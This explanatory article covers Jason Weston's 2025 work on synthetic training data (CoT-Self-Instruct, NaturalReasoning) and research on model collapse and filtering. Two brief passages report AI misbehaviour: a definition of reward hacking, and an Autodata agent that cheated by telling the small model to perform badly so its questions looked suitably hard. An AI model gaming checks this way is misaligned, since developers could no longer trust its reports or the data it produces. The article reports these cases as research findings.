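# Jason Weston's 2025 work on synthetic reasoning data and output diversity: CoT-Self-Instruct, NaturalReasoning and Diverse Preference Optimization

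## Background: training a language model on its own text, and the risk of model collapse

Synthetic data is training text written by a model rather than a person. Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from enormous amounts of text. Demand for good human writing now exceeds the supply, so developers increasingly have models write more. In 2025 Jason Weston and colleagues at Meta and New York University published three papers on training models with such text. In CoT-Self-Instruct (first author Ping Yu), a model reasons step by step before it writes a new practice question. In NaturalReasoning, led by Weizhe Yuan, a model writes questions from web documents. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), led by Jack Lanchantin, changes a common training method to make a model's answers more varied.

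A model trained on its own output can learn its own mistakes, and over many rounds it may stop producing the kinds of text it rarely wrote to begin with. Researchers call severe cases "model collapse", though they disagree about when it happens and, to some extent, about what the term means.

Weston is a research scientist at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. *Autodata* (2026), by Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, still listed him there in July 2026. Columbia University's *Machine Learning and AI Seminar Series* (2025) also lists him as a visiting research professor at New York University. He earned his doctorate at Royal Holloway, University of London, and worked at NEC Labs America and Google before Meta, according to his official Meta AI biography, *Jason Weston*.

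In his Columbia talk on 12 December 2025, Weston argued that fully intelligent systems will be able to improve every part of themselves, including their training data and rewards. Weston and Foerster (2025) are much warier in a paper from the same month, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They call autonomous self-improvement "fraught with danger" and instead propose "co-improvement", in which AI is built to do research with people, who can then steer at each step. They think this would be faster as well as safer, since people and models are still good at different things. They still expect the end product to be a superintelligent system that can improve itself. In his newsletter, Import AI (2025), Jack Clark called the goal sensible but possibly hard to achieve. Weston's colleagues have meanwhile continued to automate training. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026),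 with Weston among the co-authors, use models that have finished their training to pretrain better ones in *Self-Improving Pretraining*. In *Autodata*, an AI agent writes training questions, tests them on two other models and revises them.

### One round of a self-training loop

In a self-training loop, a model's own output, usually after filtering, becomes its next training data. A round typically starts with a set of questions written by people or by a model. The model answers each question several times, and the answers differ because it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. The answers are then scored, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The adjusted model answers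 the next batch of questions.

Developers can score a model's answer to a mathematics problem mechanically, by comparing it with the target answer stored with the question. But when a model wrote the question, a model often wrote the target answer too, and it may be wrong. A request for a short story has no target answer, so developers use a reward model, which is trained to score responses for quality, typically on many cases in which a person picked the better of two responses. A reward model only estimates what people would prefer. If training optimizes heavily for its scores, some responses will score well for reasons other than quality. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Weston and Foerster list it among the open problems of models that learn from their own generations.

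The simplest way to train on the scored answers is supervised fine-tuning. Developers discard the bad answers, so the model learns nothing from them, and train the model to imitate the good ones by adjusting its weights to make each token more probable given the tokens before it.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, uses the bad answers as well. Each training example holds a question, a chosen response and a rejected response. DPO adjusts the model's weights to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring each response's change in probability against a frozen copy of the starting model. Because only the gap between these changes matters, both responses may become less likely, as long as the rejected one loses more probability. Each pair has less effect on the weights as its gap widens.

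Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which a model answers the same question several times and learns from how each answer scores relative to the others. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. It then adjusts the model's weights in proportion to these adjusted scores. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

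That last property makes the difficulty of the questions very important. Kulikov and colleagues encountered this problem with legal questions that a large model had written using the CoT-Self-Instruct approach. The small model they wanted to train averaged only 0.159 on these questions, and many of its attempts scored zero. Their agent then used feedback from a judging model to rewrite the questions, taking about five rounds for each. Afterward, the small model's average was 0.283, and its scores varied more between attempts at the same question.

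Weston's 2025 papers build on two earlier ones. In *Self-Instruct*, which Yizhong Wang and colleagues published in 2022, people give a model a few seed questions as examples. The model writes similar new tasks and responses to them, then trains on the result. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which Weizhe Yuan, Weston and others published in 2024, the model also judges its own responses, and those judgments become the preferences used in the next round of training. Weston and Foerster list the unsolved problems with synthetic tasks as quality, correctness, diversity and whether the gains carry over to non-synthetic tasks. They also ask how to check that a model's judgments of its own responses are reliable.

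In distillation, a model learns new information from the responses of another, usually stronger, model. When a model trains on its own answers, the text contains nothing it could not already produce, so anything new has to come from the questions or the scoring. Checking sums with a calculator adds information, but a model that judges its own answers may add little, since it can miss the same errors it made when writing them.

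### How a copy of a copy degrades

Without the scoring, the loop is only a model copying itself. The simplest case is a normal distribution, or bell curve. We draw n samples from it and fit a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve under which those samples are most probable. The new curve's centre is the samples' average, and its variance, a measure of spread, is their mean squared distance from that average. We then draw n new samples from the fitted curve, fit again, and repeat.

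Samples always lie a little closer to their own average than to the true centre. The fitted variance therefore comes out slightly too small, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n, and the shortfall compounds:

expected variance after k rounds = (1 − 1/n)^k × original variance

With n = 100, each round loses 1% of what remains. About 37% (0.99^100) is left after 100 rounds, and less than 1% after 500.

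Rare outcomes disappear much faster than the variance shrinks. A value at least three standard deviations from the centre comes up about once in 370 draws from the original curve. If 37% of the variance is left and the centre has not moved, a value that far from the centre comes up less than once in a million draws.

A standard correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n when computing the variance, removes the bias, and the expected variance then stays level for ever. But it does not save the typical run. After 100 rounds the median run still has only about 36% of its variance left, and the average holds up because a few runs have grown very wide. (Without the correction the median run is down to about 13%.)

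Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved the limiting result for the corrected estimator in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). With a fixed sample size, the variance shrinks to zero with probability one, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit because the centre drifts a little further each round. They also studied a case closer to text, in which each of a set of separate outcomes has its own probability. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in a thousand, and a model writes a thousand sentences to train its successor. There is about a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case it is permanently lost if the successor has no other source.

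Researchers distinguish early model collapse, in which a model loses the improbable content in the tails of the distribution, from late collapse, in which its distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variety. The main cause is training on finite samples. Collapse can be worse if the model is too simple to represent the data or the training procedure introduces distortions.

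Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters (adjustable weights), and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned the model on the real text, then, for each 64-token block of that text, had it write the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset, had it write another, and so on. They ran the whole experiment five times.

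The experiment measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step of a real text, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real data lowered it from 115 to 34. When no real data was kept after the first generation, performance got worse, with a reported loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The wording is ambiguous, but an increase of 20 to 28 points fits better than a rise from 20 to 28, because the model trained on real data scored 34. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor.

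The decline is easier to see in the outputs. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the model's first generation continued with muddled but recognisable sentences about architecture. The fifth produced a long list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The team penalised repetition in case it was causing the decline, but later generations did even worse. The outputs narrowed, with more text that the original model would have found very probable, but they also accumulated new errors, with a small but growing share of text that the original model would almost never have produced.

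This is good evidence that collapse can happen, but weaker evidence that it will happen in practice. The model was tiny by current standards, and the researchers did not filter its output. They also generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so favours common text over rare text even before any training.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

The harshest condition in that experiment is that each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the old data is kept. They trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each new model was trained from scratch, either on only the stories its predecessor had written or on those stories plus all the earlier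 data, including the original collection.

When each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, error on held-out stories rose with every generation, for all model sizes and temperatures tested. When the new data was added to the earlier data, error stayed level or fell. Accumulating data also gives later models more to train on, which could alone have explained the result. The team therefore tested datasets that grew at the same rate but were generated afresh each time, and those models still got worse, though more slowly.

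They also worked out why, for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and then generates the data for the next fit. Let d be the number of inputs, T the number of data points added per round and σ² the variance of the noise. After n rounds the error on fresh data is:

- replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n
- accumulating: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

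The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. After ten rounds, replacement has multiplied the initial error by 10 and accumulation by about 1.55. Accumulation adds less error because it dilutes each round's data. The data from round i makes up only 1/i of the total when it arrives, and squaring the error turns this into 1/i². If each round trains only on fresh synthetic data, in growing amounts, the error grows with the logarithm of n, which is slower than under replacement but still without limit.

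Accumulating data does not fully solve the problem. When the same team trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error without stopping it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but minor details like glasses and accessories disappeared, as one would expect in early collapse. The team also cites earlier work by Martínez and colleagues, in which a different kind of image model deteriorated quickly on a much smaller dataset even though the data accumulated. In the language experiment, the "real" data was itself synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories. The experiment therefore shows that keeping a fixed set of original data stops later models from drifting, but it is weaker evidence about how well a small model would preserve the odder parts of human writing.

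The dispute is partly about how to define collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsed when its error grows without bound. By their definition, a model whose error levels off has not collapsed, even if it no longer produces some kinds of output, such as images of glasses. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that shifting definitions have muddled the literature. Their example is an earlier version of the Shumailov paper, which defines early and late collapse but then proves that expected error diverges, a result that matches neither definition.

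In the bell curve example, whether the model collapses depends on whether we judge the average or the individual run. With the corrected estimator, the average variance never falls, yet nearly every individual run narrows. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging the individual run, because a developer trains a large model once and doesn't see the average of many attempts. It defines collapse as the model's parameters being almost certain, over enough generations, to end up at least some fixed distance from the truth, however large the sample at each step. This standard seems more useful for anyone about to train a model repeatedly on its own output, but it applies to simple parametric models, and nobody can measure how far a language model's weights are from "the truth".

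### Whether a filter prevents collapse

Most of the theory on both sides leaves out the step of scoring and filtering samples, even though practical self-training loops nearly always include it. In the linear regression setting, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) adds a verifier that inspects the synthetic samples and lets only some of them into the next fit. The retrained model can then be strictly better than its predecessor, at least in the short term, depending on how much synthetic data there is and how selective and biased the verifier is.

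Over many rounds of training, the verifier's bias is the main worry. If a verifier consistently favours a certain kind of slightly wrong answer, it lets more of them through in every round, the model moves towards them, and nothing else in the loop corrects the shift. The model might well converge on the verifier's errors instead of collapsing. A checker that compares a number with a correct target answer is about as unbiased as a filter can be. A reward model is more biased, and a model that grades its own work is probably worse still. A strict filter removes mistakes but also leaves fewer samples to train on.

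Other recent work also suggests that collapse may be avoidable. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) proposes using neural networks as the filters. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026), a study of simplified neural networks, finds that generations of learners training on generated data can stabilise on a structured dataset. Its theory does not yet cover nonlinearity, which all practical language models have. Studies of regression and linear networks can help identify which quantities matter, but developers cannot use them to predict how many rounds of training on its own text a large model will withstand with a particular reward model as the filter.

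### Narrowing within a single round

Model collapse develops over generations of models, but a model can also lose variety in a single round of preference training, because that training shifts probability towards whatever kind of response scores best. Diversity loss is a fall in the variety of a model's responses to one prompt, caused by training. For example, a hundred stories generated from the same prompt may share a plot and a hero's name. This can happen even if people wrote every training response, so the remedy of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, keeping the old data, does not address it directly. A better verifier does not address it directly either if it only picks the best response, because the near-identical stories may all be good.

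The two problems can worsen each other when a model narrowed by preference training writes the next generation's training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that when they replaced the data each round, error rose faster with sampling at a temperature of 0.3, which makes a model favor its most likely tokens, than at 1.0. Preference training is not quite equivalent to low-temperature sampling, but it similarly reduces rare content in the output, so a successor trained only on that output would have less rare content to learn from.

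## CoT-Self-Instruct: questions that a model reasons its way to

CoT-Self-Instruct, which Ping Yu, Weston and colleagues published in July 2025, adds a chain of thought (CoT) to Self-Instruct, so the model reasons about the example tasks before it writes a new one. The team also filters the new tasks before training on them.

For mathematics and science, CoT-Self-Instruct gives the model two seed questions and instructs it to write a new, self-contained question of comparable difficulty, with an answer that can be checked in one step, such as a whole number or a choice from A to D. The model reasons step by step, writes the question and then solves it to produce the target answer.

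For open-ended tasks, such as drafting a letter, the model lists the elements the seed prompts share, plans a new prompt and then writes it.

### Filtering the questions

A question that a model invents may be nonsense, or its target answer may be wrong. To apply the Answer-Consistency filter, the team has a model make several independent attempts at each new question, and drops the question if the most common answer differs from the target answer. For the Self-Consistency filter, the team ignores the target answer and keeps a question if at least half of the attempts give the same answer.

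Suppose a model writes the question "How many squares have all four corners on a 5-by-5 grid of dots?" The right answer is 50, but anyone who overlooks the tilted squares gets 30. If the model makes that mistake and stores 30 as the target answer, but most of the fresh attempts reach 50, Answer-Consistency removes the question, so training never rewards the wrong answer.

Suppose instead that the model stored 50 but overlooks the tilted squares in most of its fresh attempts. The filter then removes a sound question with a correct target answer only because it is hard. If the model overlooks them both when writing the question and in most of its attempts, the question passes with the wrong target answer.

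The third filter, RIP (Rejecting Instruction Preferences), needs no target answer. A model responds to the prompt several times, a reward model scores the responses, and the lowest score becomes the prompt's score. Yu, Yuan and colleagues introduced RIP in *R.I.P* (2025). They reasoned that a model has to guess what a vague or contradictory prompt means, so at least some of its responses will be bad. They originally used three measures: the worst response's score, its length, and the gap between the best and worst scores. With these, they kept only 4,538 of 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The share of prompts that two large models rated as poor fell from 22.9% to 8.9%.

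That work applied one cut-off per measure to the whole dataset, which also changed the mix of topics. Potentially unsafe prompts fell from about 12% of the data to zero, because models tend to refuse them in short responses that score badly. The gap measure also removed coding and other technical requests that, as Yu and colleagues noted, were not necessarily bad. CoT-Self-Instruct instead applies RIP separately within each seed prompt, to keep the filter from shifting the topic mix.

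### Results in mathematics and science

The seeds were 893 questions with checkable answers from s1k, a set of about 1,000 difficult problems chosen for training reasoning models. Qwen3-4B, Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter model, wrote 5,000 new questions. The team then used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, the same model before Alibaba trained it to follow instructions and reason at length.

They compared the results with training on s1k itself and on OpenMathReasoning, a large collection of competition-style problems, mostly from an online forum. The scores below are averages over four tests. MATH500 has 500 competition-level mathematics problems. AMC and AIME are American school competitions, and AIME is much harder. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science.

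| Training data | Examples | Average score (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 36.1 |
| s1k | 893 | 44.6 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 10,000 | 47.5 |
| Self-Instruct, no reasoning | 5,000 | 42.7 |
| Self-Instruct questions, reasoned answers | 5,000 | 49.5 |
| The same, with Self-Consistency | 3,467 | 53.6 |
| The same, with RIP | 2,254 | 54.5 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 53.0 |
| With Self-Consistency | 4,034 | 55.1 |
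| With RIP | 2,419 | 56.2 |
| With Answer-Consistency | 2,926 | 57.2 |
| With Answer-Consistency, more data | 10,000 | 58.7 |

Without filtering, reasoning raises the average by 10.3 points, from 42.7 to 53.0. Reasoning about the answers accounts for 6.8 of those points, and reasoning about the questions, which is the new part of the method, adds the other 3.5.

The 42.7 is a weak baseline because most of its target answers were probably wrong. When the team applied Answer-Consistency to those 5,000 questions, only 646 passed. Yet for 3,369 of the 5,000, at least half of the model's fresh attempts agreed on an answer. So the model could settle on an answer to most of the questions when it reasoned, but that answer usually differed from the stored target.

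A fairer comparison is with filtered Self-Instruct questions that have reasoned answers. The best of these sets scores 54.5, which is higher than unfiltered CoT-Self-Instruct but 2.7 points below the version with Answer-Consistency. When the team cut every training set to 893 examples, CoT-Self-Instruct led by 2.0 points (54.2 against 52.2). This lead is small, since a single AIME problem is worth about three points on that test. It is less likely to be due to chance, though, because reasoned questions also scored higher when the team chose Qwen3-4B's target answers by majority vote or with a reward model.

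Solving the question in the same pass as writing it doesn't seem to help in itself. A variant in which the model reasoned about the question but left the answer to a separate attempt averaged 53.4, about the same as the full method's 53.0. The built-in solution is useful mainly because Answer-Consistency can compare it with the majority vote. Even so, the variant reached 56.5 with RIP, less than a point below the full method with its best filter.

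The comparison with s1k is more striking, but it doesn't show that model-written questions are generally better than curated ones. With 893 examples each and Qwen3-4B supplying all the answers, training on even unfiltered Self-Instruct questions gave a score of 49.1, against 43.8 for s1k. The gap is most likely due to difficulty. The s1k questions are hard, and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question it gets wrong every time. The synthetic questions came from a small model, and the consistency filters favour those that model can answer reliably.

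The curated s1k questions did better under a different training method. In *MathAgent* (2026), one large model answered the questions from every dataset, and other models then trained on its answers. Training on s1k beat training on Magpie, a method that has a model write questions from a single minimal prompt. *MathAgent*'s own synthetic questions, which were more structured, did better still. The best choice of questions seems to depend on the model being trained and the training method.

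### How much of this is self-training?

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base learned from questions and answers that Qwen3-4B wrote, although the name CoT-Self-Instruct suggests a model that teaches itself. Qwen3-4B is Qwen3-4B-Base after much further training by Alibaba. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), that training was largely distillation from a larger Qwen3 model, with either 32 billion or 235 billion parameters.

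The target answers can pass a stronger model's knowledge to the base model, including knowledge that Qwen3-4B acquired from its much larger teachers, because they determine which of the base model's own attempts earn a reward. This isn't distillation in the usual sense, since GRPO doesn't have the base model imitate Qwen3-4B's responses.

When the team repeated the experiment with the base model supplying the answers, the averages dropped to between about 41 and 45. Without filtering, the average was 42.5 for reasoned questions and 42.1 for Self-Instruct questions. With the best filter for each, the averages were 44.6 and 42.9. Scores fell across the tests. For unfiltered reasoned questions, MATH500 fell from about 84 to about 76, and GPQA-Diamond from about 44 to about 31.

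In these runs Qwen3-4B still wrote the reasoned questions. In the team's closest run to true self-training, the base model wrote the questions after reasoning and also answered them, and a majority vote decided the target answers. This run averaged 42.3, against 42.5 with the base model's Self-Instruct questions. Both are about six points above the untrained model, so the base model improved by training on its own material, but reasoning about the questions did not raise the average further.

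This may partly reflect the choice of model. A base model has had little training in following instructions, and the CoT-Self-Instruct prompt contains several at once. A model with more training might benefit more from reasoning about its own questions. Still, most of the main reported improvement depends on a stronger model's answers, so the result is better evidence for using a capable teacher than for training a model only on its own output.

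### Results on open-ended requests

For open-ended requests, the team used DPO to train Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares its responses with a reference model's and the score is adjusted for length, and on Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder user requests. The scores below are averages over both tests and two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

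The model scored 27.1 before this training and 46.8 after training on human prompts from WildChat. Training on Self-Instruct prompts gave 47.4, and training on CoT-Self-Instruct prompts gave 53.9. RIP filtering raised the score to 50.7 with human prompts and 54.7 with CoT-Self-Instruct prompts. The gain was much larger for human prompts, probably because real users write more fragments and unclear requests than a model does.

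The amount or kind of reasoning matters. With a shorter template that only asks for a chain of thought before the new task, the average was 46.6, slightly worse than with no reasoning. The full template also tells the model what to analyse and plan, so some of the benefit may come from this guidance rather than from the reasoning itself.

The team got higher scores from online DPO, in which the model generates new responses during training instead of learning from pairs collected beforehand. CoT-Self-Instruct prompts scored 67.1 and human prompts 63.1, but this time only the synthetic prompts had been filtered with RIP. In ordinary DPO, filtering raised the human prompts' score by 3.9 points, almost as much as the 4.0-point gap here, so the online result is weak evidence about which source of prompts is better.

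### Later tests of the idea

Outside groups have mostly tested related methods rather than CoT-Self-Instruct itself. In *PromptCoT 2.0* (2025), a model also reasons before it writes a problem, but it starts from a set of concepts instead of seed questions. *PromptCoT 2.0* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model did better when trained on 4.8 million of these prompts, with responses, than when trained on OpenMathReasoning. This supports the general approach, though at a scale several hundred times larger than Ping Yu's experiment.

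Writing longer practical tasks is much harder. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), AI agents receive an existing task in a field such as software engineering or scientific computing and have to write a new one with a similar structure. They can also see how the model they are writing for performed on the original task. No agent scored above 20 out of 100.

One weakness of CoT-Self-Instruct is that the model writing the questions gets no feedback on whether they suit the model being trained. Kulikov and colleagues in Weston's group returned to this problem in 2026. Their legal questions had been too hard, but their questions about computer science papers were too easy. On the computer science questions made with CoT-Self-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.677 and one about a hundred times larger scored 0.696, so the questions hardly distinguished the two. An AI agent then tried new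 questions, typically for six or seven rounds, until it found one on which the larger model did clearly better.

The small model trained on 1,300 questions of each kind. On a test of the agent's questions, its score rose from 0.366 to 0.500 with CoT-Self-Instruct data and to 0.632 with the agent's data. The agent's data also produced the higher score on the CoT-Self-Instruct test, 0.774 compared with 0.727. One model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the questions, supplied the training rewards and graded these tests, which could have inflated the scores. But in the legal experiment, where GPT-5 also graded the answers, the agent's data again produced the higher score, 0.441 compared with 0.377.

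The agent sometimes cheated, for example by telling the small model to perform badly so that a question would look suitably hard. In a related experiment on mathematics and physics, about half of the problems that the small model newly answered correctly were ones on which it had previously run out of space before finishing. This was true with both kinds of data, so training on synthetic questions may partly teach the model to reason more briefly.

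The question writer can also be trained alongside the solver. In *SynCo* (2026), the solver averaged 78.72% on eight mathematics benchmarks when the writer was trained too, and 75.85% when the writer stayed fixed. The questions remained novel and high-quality by *SynCo*'s measures, but they became less useful to the solver as training went on.

CoT-Self-Instruct does not show whether questions would become more alike if a model kept writing them. Ping Yu's team ran a single round, from human-curated seeds, and did not measure how varied the new questions were. Higher test scores don't show that the questions were varied, since a narrow set may be enough to improve a small model on a few benchmarks. The filters could also make repetition worse. If each round's surviving questions seeded the next, Answer-Consistency would keep favouring the kinds of problem that the model already answers reliably.

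In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a later paper from the group, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) note that methods like Self-Instruct often generate redundant problems. To reduce this repetition, they replaced the seed questions with 9,573 topics from standard classifications of mathematics and physics. For each topic, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, described 40 different skills that a problem could test, then reasoned its way to a problem for each. That produced 382,920 problems, of which 248,748 survived filtering, which required at least five of eight attempts to agree on the answer.

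The list of topics guarantees a range of subjects, but the 40 problems on one topic may still be similar to each other. Kulikov and colleagues also checked their questions one at a time, and left measuring the diversity of a whole dataset to future work.

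## NaturalReasoning: questions written from web documents

A model that writes new questions from a few seed questions tends to write ones similar to those seeds. In *NaturalReasoning*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead gave the model a different web document for each question. They posted the paper in February 2025 and had changed some of its figures and claims by the third version. They published it at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference.

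### From web page to question

The documents came from DCLM-baseline and FineMath, two public collections of web text for pretraining. Meta's Llama3.3-70B-Instruct scored each document on whether it contained a complete problem, how difficult the problem was, how accurate the text was and how much reasoning it showed. Full marks for difficulty required a problem that skilled non-experts could not solve after half an hour of searching the internet.

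From each top-rated document, the model wrote an exam question that made sense without the document. (WebInstruct, an earlier dataset, extracted existing questions from web pages.) If the document contained a correct solution, the model also condensed it into a reference answer. Llama3.3-70B-Instruct then wrote a full response to every question for use in training other models.

The team removed near-duplicates and questions that shared a run of 13 words with any of four benchmarks. The benchmark check removed only 0.026% of the questions. The two steps left 2.8 million questions, 81.68% of which have target answers. But about half of all the questions have a target answer of ten words or more, which a program can't mark by simple comparison.

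The public release is smaller. Fan, Wang and Liu (2025) counted about 1.15 million questions in it for *MegaScience*, an independent evaluation from Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

### Checks on quality and difficulty

Model judges rated 93% of the questions as high quality. The first version of the paper reported 98%, but its judge was Llama3.3-70B-Instruct, the same model that wrote the questions. That version counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as high quality.

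Two expert annotators gave lower scores than the model did. They rated 100 questions from each of five datasets, and those from NaturalReasoning had the highest average, 6.46. WebInstruct came second with 5.92. If the annotators used the same scale as the model, the average NaturalReasoning question falls just short of high quality. The lead over WebInstruct is uncertain with so few questions. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 0.54-point lead would be a little under two standard errors.

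Some of the paper's examples are school exercises. One is to find the speed of a stream, given how far a boat travels upstream and downstream in the same time. The model was supposed to select graduate-level material, so it evidently applied the standard loosely.

Yuan and colleagues estimated difficulty from the length of Llama3.3-70B-Instruct's responses. The median was 434 words, compared with 354 for OpenMathInstruct-2, a large set of model-written mathematics problems. Length is a weak measure of difficulty because many NaturalReasoning questions call for a discussion of implications or a detailed explanation, which lengthens a response whether or not the question is hard. When Fan and colleagues trained a model on only the questions with the longest responses, it did slightly worse than one trained on a random selection of the same size (56.69 against 57.41).

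They also found many more overlaps with benchmarks than Yuan's team had, partly because they checked against more benchmarks. They used a language model to spot paraphrases and removed 66,000 questions, about 6% of the public release. The overlaps don't seem to have inflated the scores, since the average rose slightly after the removal, from 57.13 to 57.44.

### Learning from a stronger model's responses

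In the first large experiment, on distillation, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Base on the responses in each dataset. The scores below are percentages after training on 2.8 million examples. MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond are subsets of MATH and GPQA, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

| Training data | MATH | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NaturalReasoning | 55.55 | 30.13 | 46.71 |
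| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 59.25 | 26.45 | 31.99 |
| WebInstruct | 14.46 | 26.12 | 37.54 |

OpenMathInstruct-2 is better for mathematics. NaturalReasoning has its clearest advantage on MMLU-Pro, where it leads WebInstruct by 9.2 points and OpenMathInstruct-2 by 14.7. NaturalReasoning's GPQA score looks less impressive, given that random guessing among four options would average 25%.

A different model wrote the responses in each dataset, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the questions. OpenMathInstruct-2 also has only 607,000 distinct questions, so its 2.8 million examples must include several solutions to many of them.

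When the team repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 million examples, the model trained on NaturalReasoning outscored the one trained on OpenMathInstruct-2 on all three tests. On GPQA, which has four-option questions, they scored 21.35% and 9.08%, both below the 25% expected from guessing. The lower-scoring model was probably failing to state its choice in the expected form, so formatting may explain part of the gap.

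In another experiment, the stronger Llama3.3-70B-Instruct learned from DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. Training on 1,000 random NaturalReasoning questions raised its average on GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and MATH-500 from 66.0 to 75.9. The random questions worked about as well as s1K-1.1, a version of the carefully hand-selected s1K set, which raised the average to 75.6.

With 100,000 questions, the average reached 78.9. The first 1,000 produced about three quarters of the total gain, perhaps because the model mostly needed to learn DeepSeek-R1's way of reasoning at length. DeepSeek's own distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on 800,000 examples, averaged 79.4. It did worse than the 100,000-question model on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro but much better on MATH-500 (94.5 against 89.8).

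Fan and colleagues found NaturalReasoning slightly less effective than their own dataset, which was made from university textbooks. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.44 over 14 tests after training on the public release, minus the overlaps, and 58.33 after training on the textbook dataset. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model scored 58.80. Training on a random 40% of the NaturalReasoning questions worked as well as training on all of them.

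Their main objection is that answers taken from the web are unreliable, and that textbooks are a better source. But their textbook answers had the advantage of being refined by the stronger DeepSeek-V3. When Llama3.3-70B-Instruct refined them instead, the textbook average was 55.50, below NaturalReasoning's. So which model refines the answers seems to matter at least as much as where the questions come from.

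### Training without an answer key

Yuan and colleagues also trained a model on its own responses. They reserved GPQA's Diamond subset for testing and selected 15,000 questions similar to the other GPQA questions. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question 32 times, and the scoring did not use the target answers.

In self-scoring, the same model reads a question and one of its responses and judges whether the response is valid. The score is the log of the probability of "yes" minus the log of the probability of "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.1, the score is about 2.1. A negative score means that the model gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". The filtered variant discards a question if all its responses score below zero.

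The team compared self-scoring with two much larger reward models and with self-consistency, which selects responses with the most common final answer. They either fine-tuned the model on the best response to each question or used DPO with a pair of responses. The table shows the average score on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which was 40.81 before training.

| Scoring method | Fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---:|---:|
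| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 41.81 | 43.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (reward model) | 42.01 | 39.65 |
| Self-consistency | 41.91 | 39.71 |
| Self-scoring | 42.35 | 43.22 |
| Self-scoring, filtered | 42.54 | 43.67 |

Filtered self-scoring with DPO did best, but its gain on GPQA-Diamond, from 31.82 to 35.02, amounts to about six of the 198 questions. Its gain on MMLU-Pro, from 49.79 to 52.31, is better evidence because that test has about 12,000 questions. The INF-ORM reward model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro, at 52.74.

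In the first version of the paper, the team wrote that self-rewarding could "even outperform strong external reward models". In the third version, they call it comparable to some of them, although the results section still says it often surpasses them. The more cautious wording fits the numbers better.

Two of the DPO runs made the model worse, although fine-tuning with the same scores had improved it. DPO also learns from the rejected response, so it needs a scorer that can identify bad responses as well as good ones. Self-consistency was especially poor at this because the team picked the rejected response at random, so it may sometimes have been correct. The Qwen reward model specialises in mathematics, which could explain why it was bad at ranking responses to science questions.

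Using the target answers to filter the training data helped only slightly. In a separate test on 12,349 of these questions, Llama3.3-70B-Instruct's response agreed with the target answer only 62% of the time, according to a model judge. Fine-tuning the smaller model on just the responses that agreed gave an average of 41.11, against 40.87 with all of the responses. The team did not try reinforcement learning with the target answers.

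Yuan and colleagues described this training in their conference slides as one iteration of DPO, so the results can't show whether self-scoring would keep working after the model had repeatedly learned from its own judgments.

### R-Zero: repeating the loop with no documents

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of one base model over several rounds, using no outside text. One copy, the Challenger, writes problems, and the other, the Solver, answers each one several times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the target. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers match the target, and the Solver then trains on the problems. With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 on general reasoning tests.

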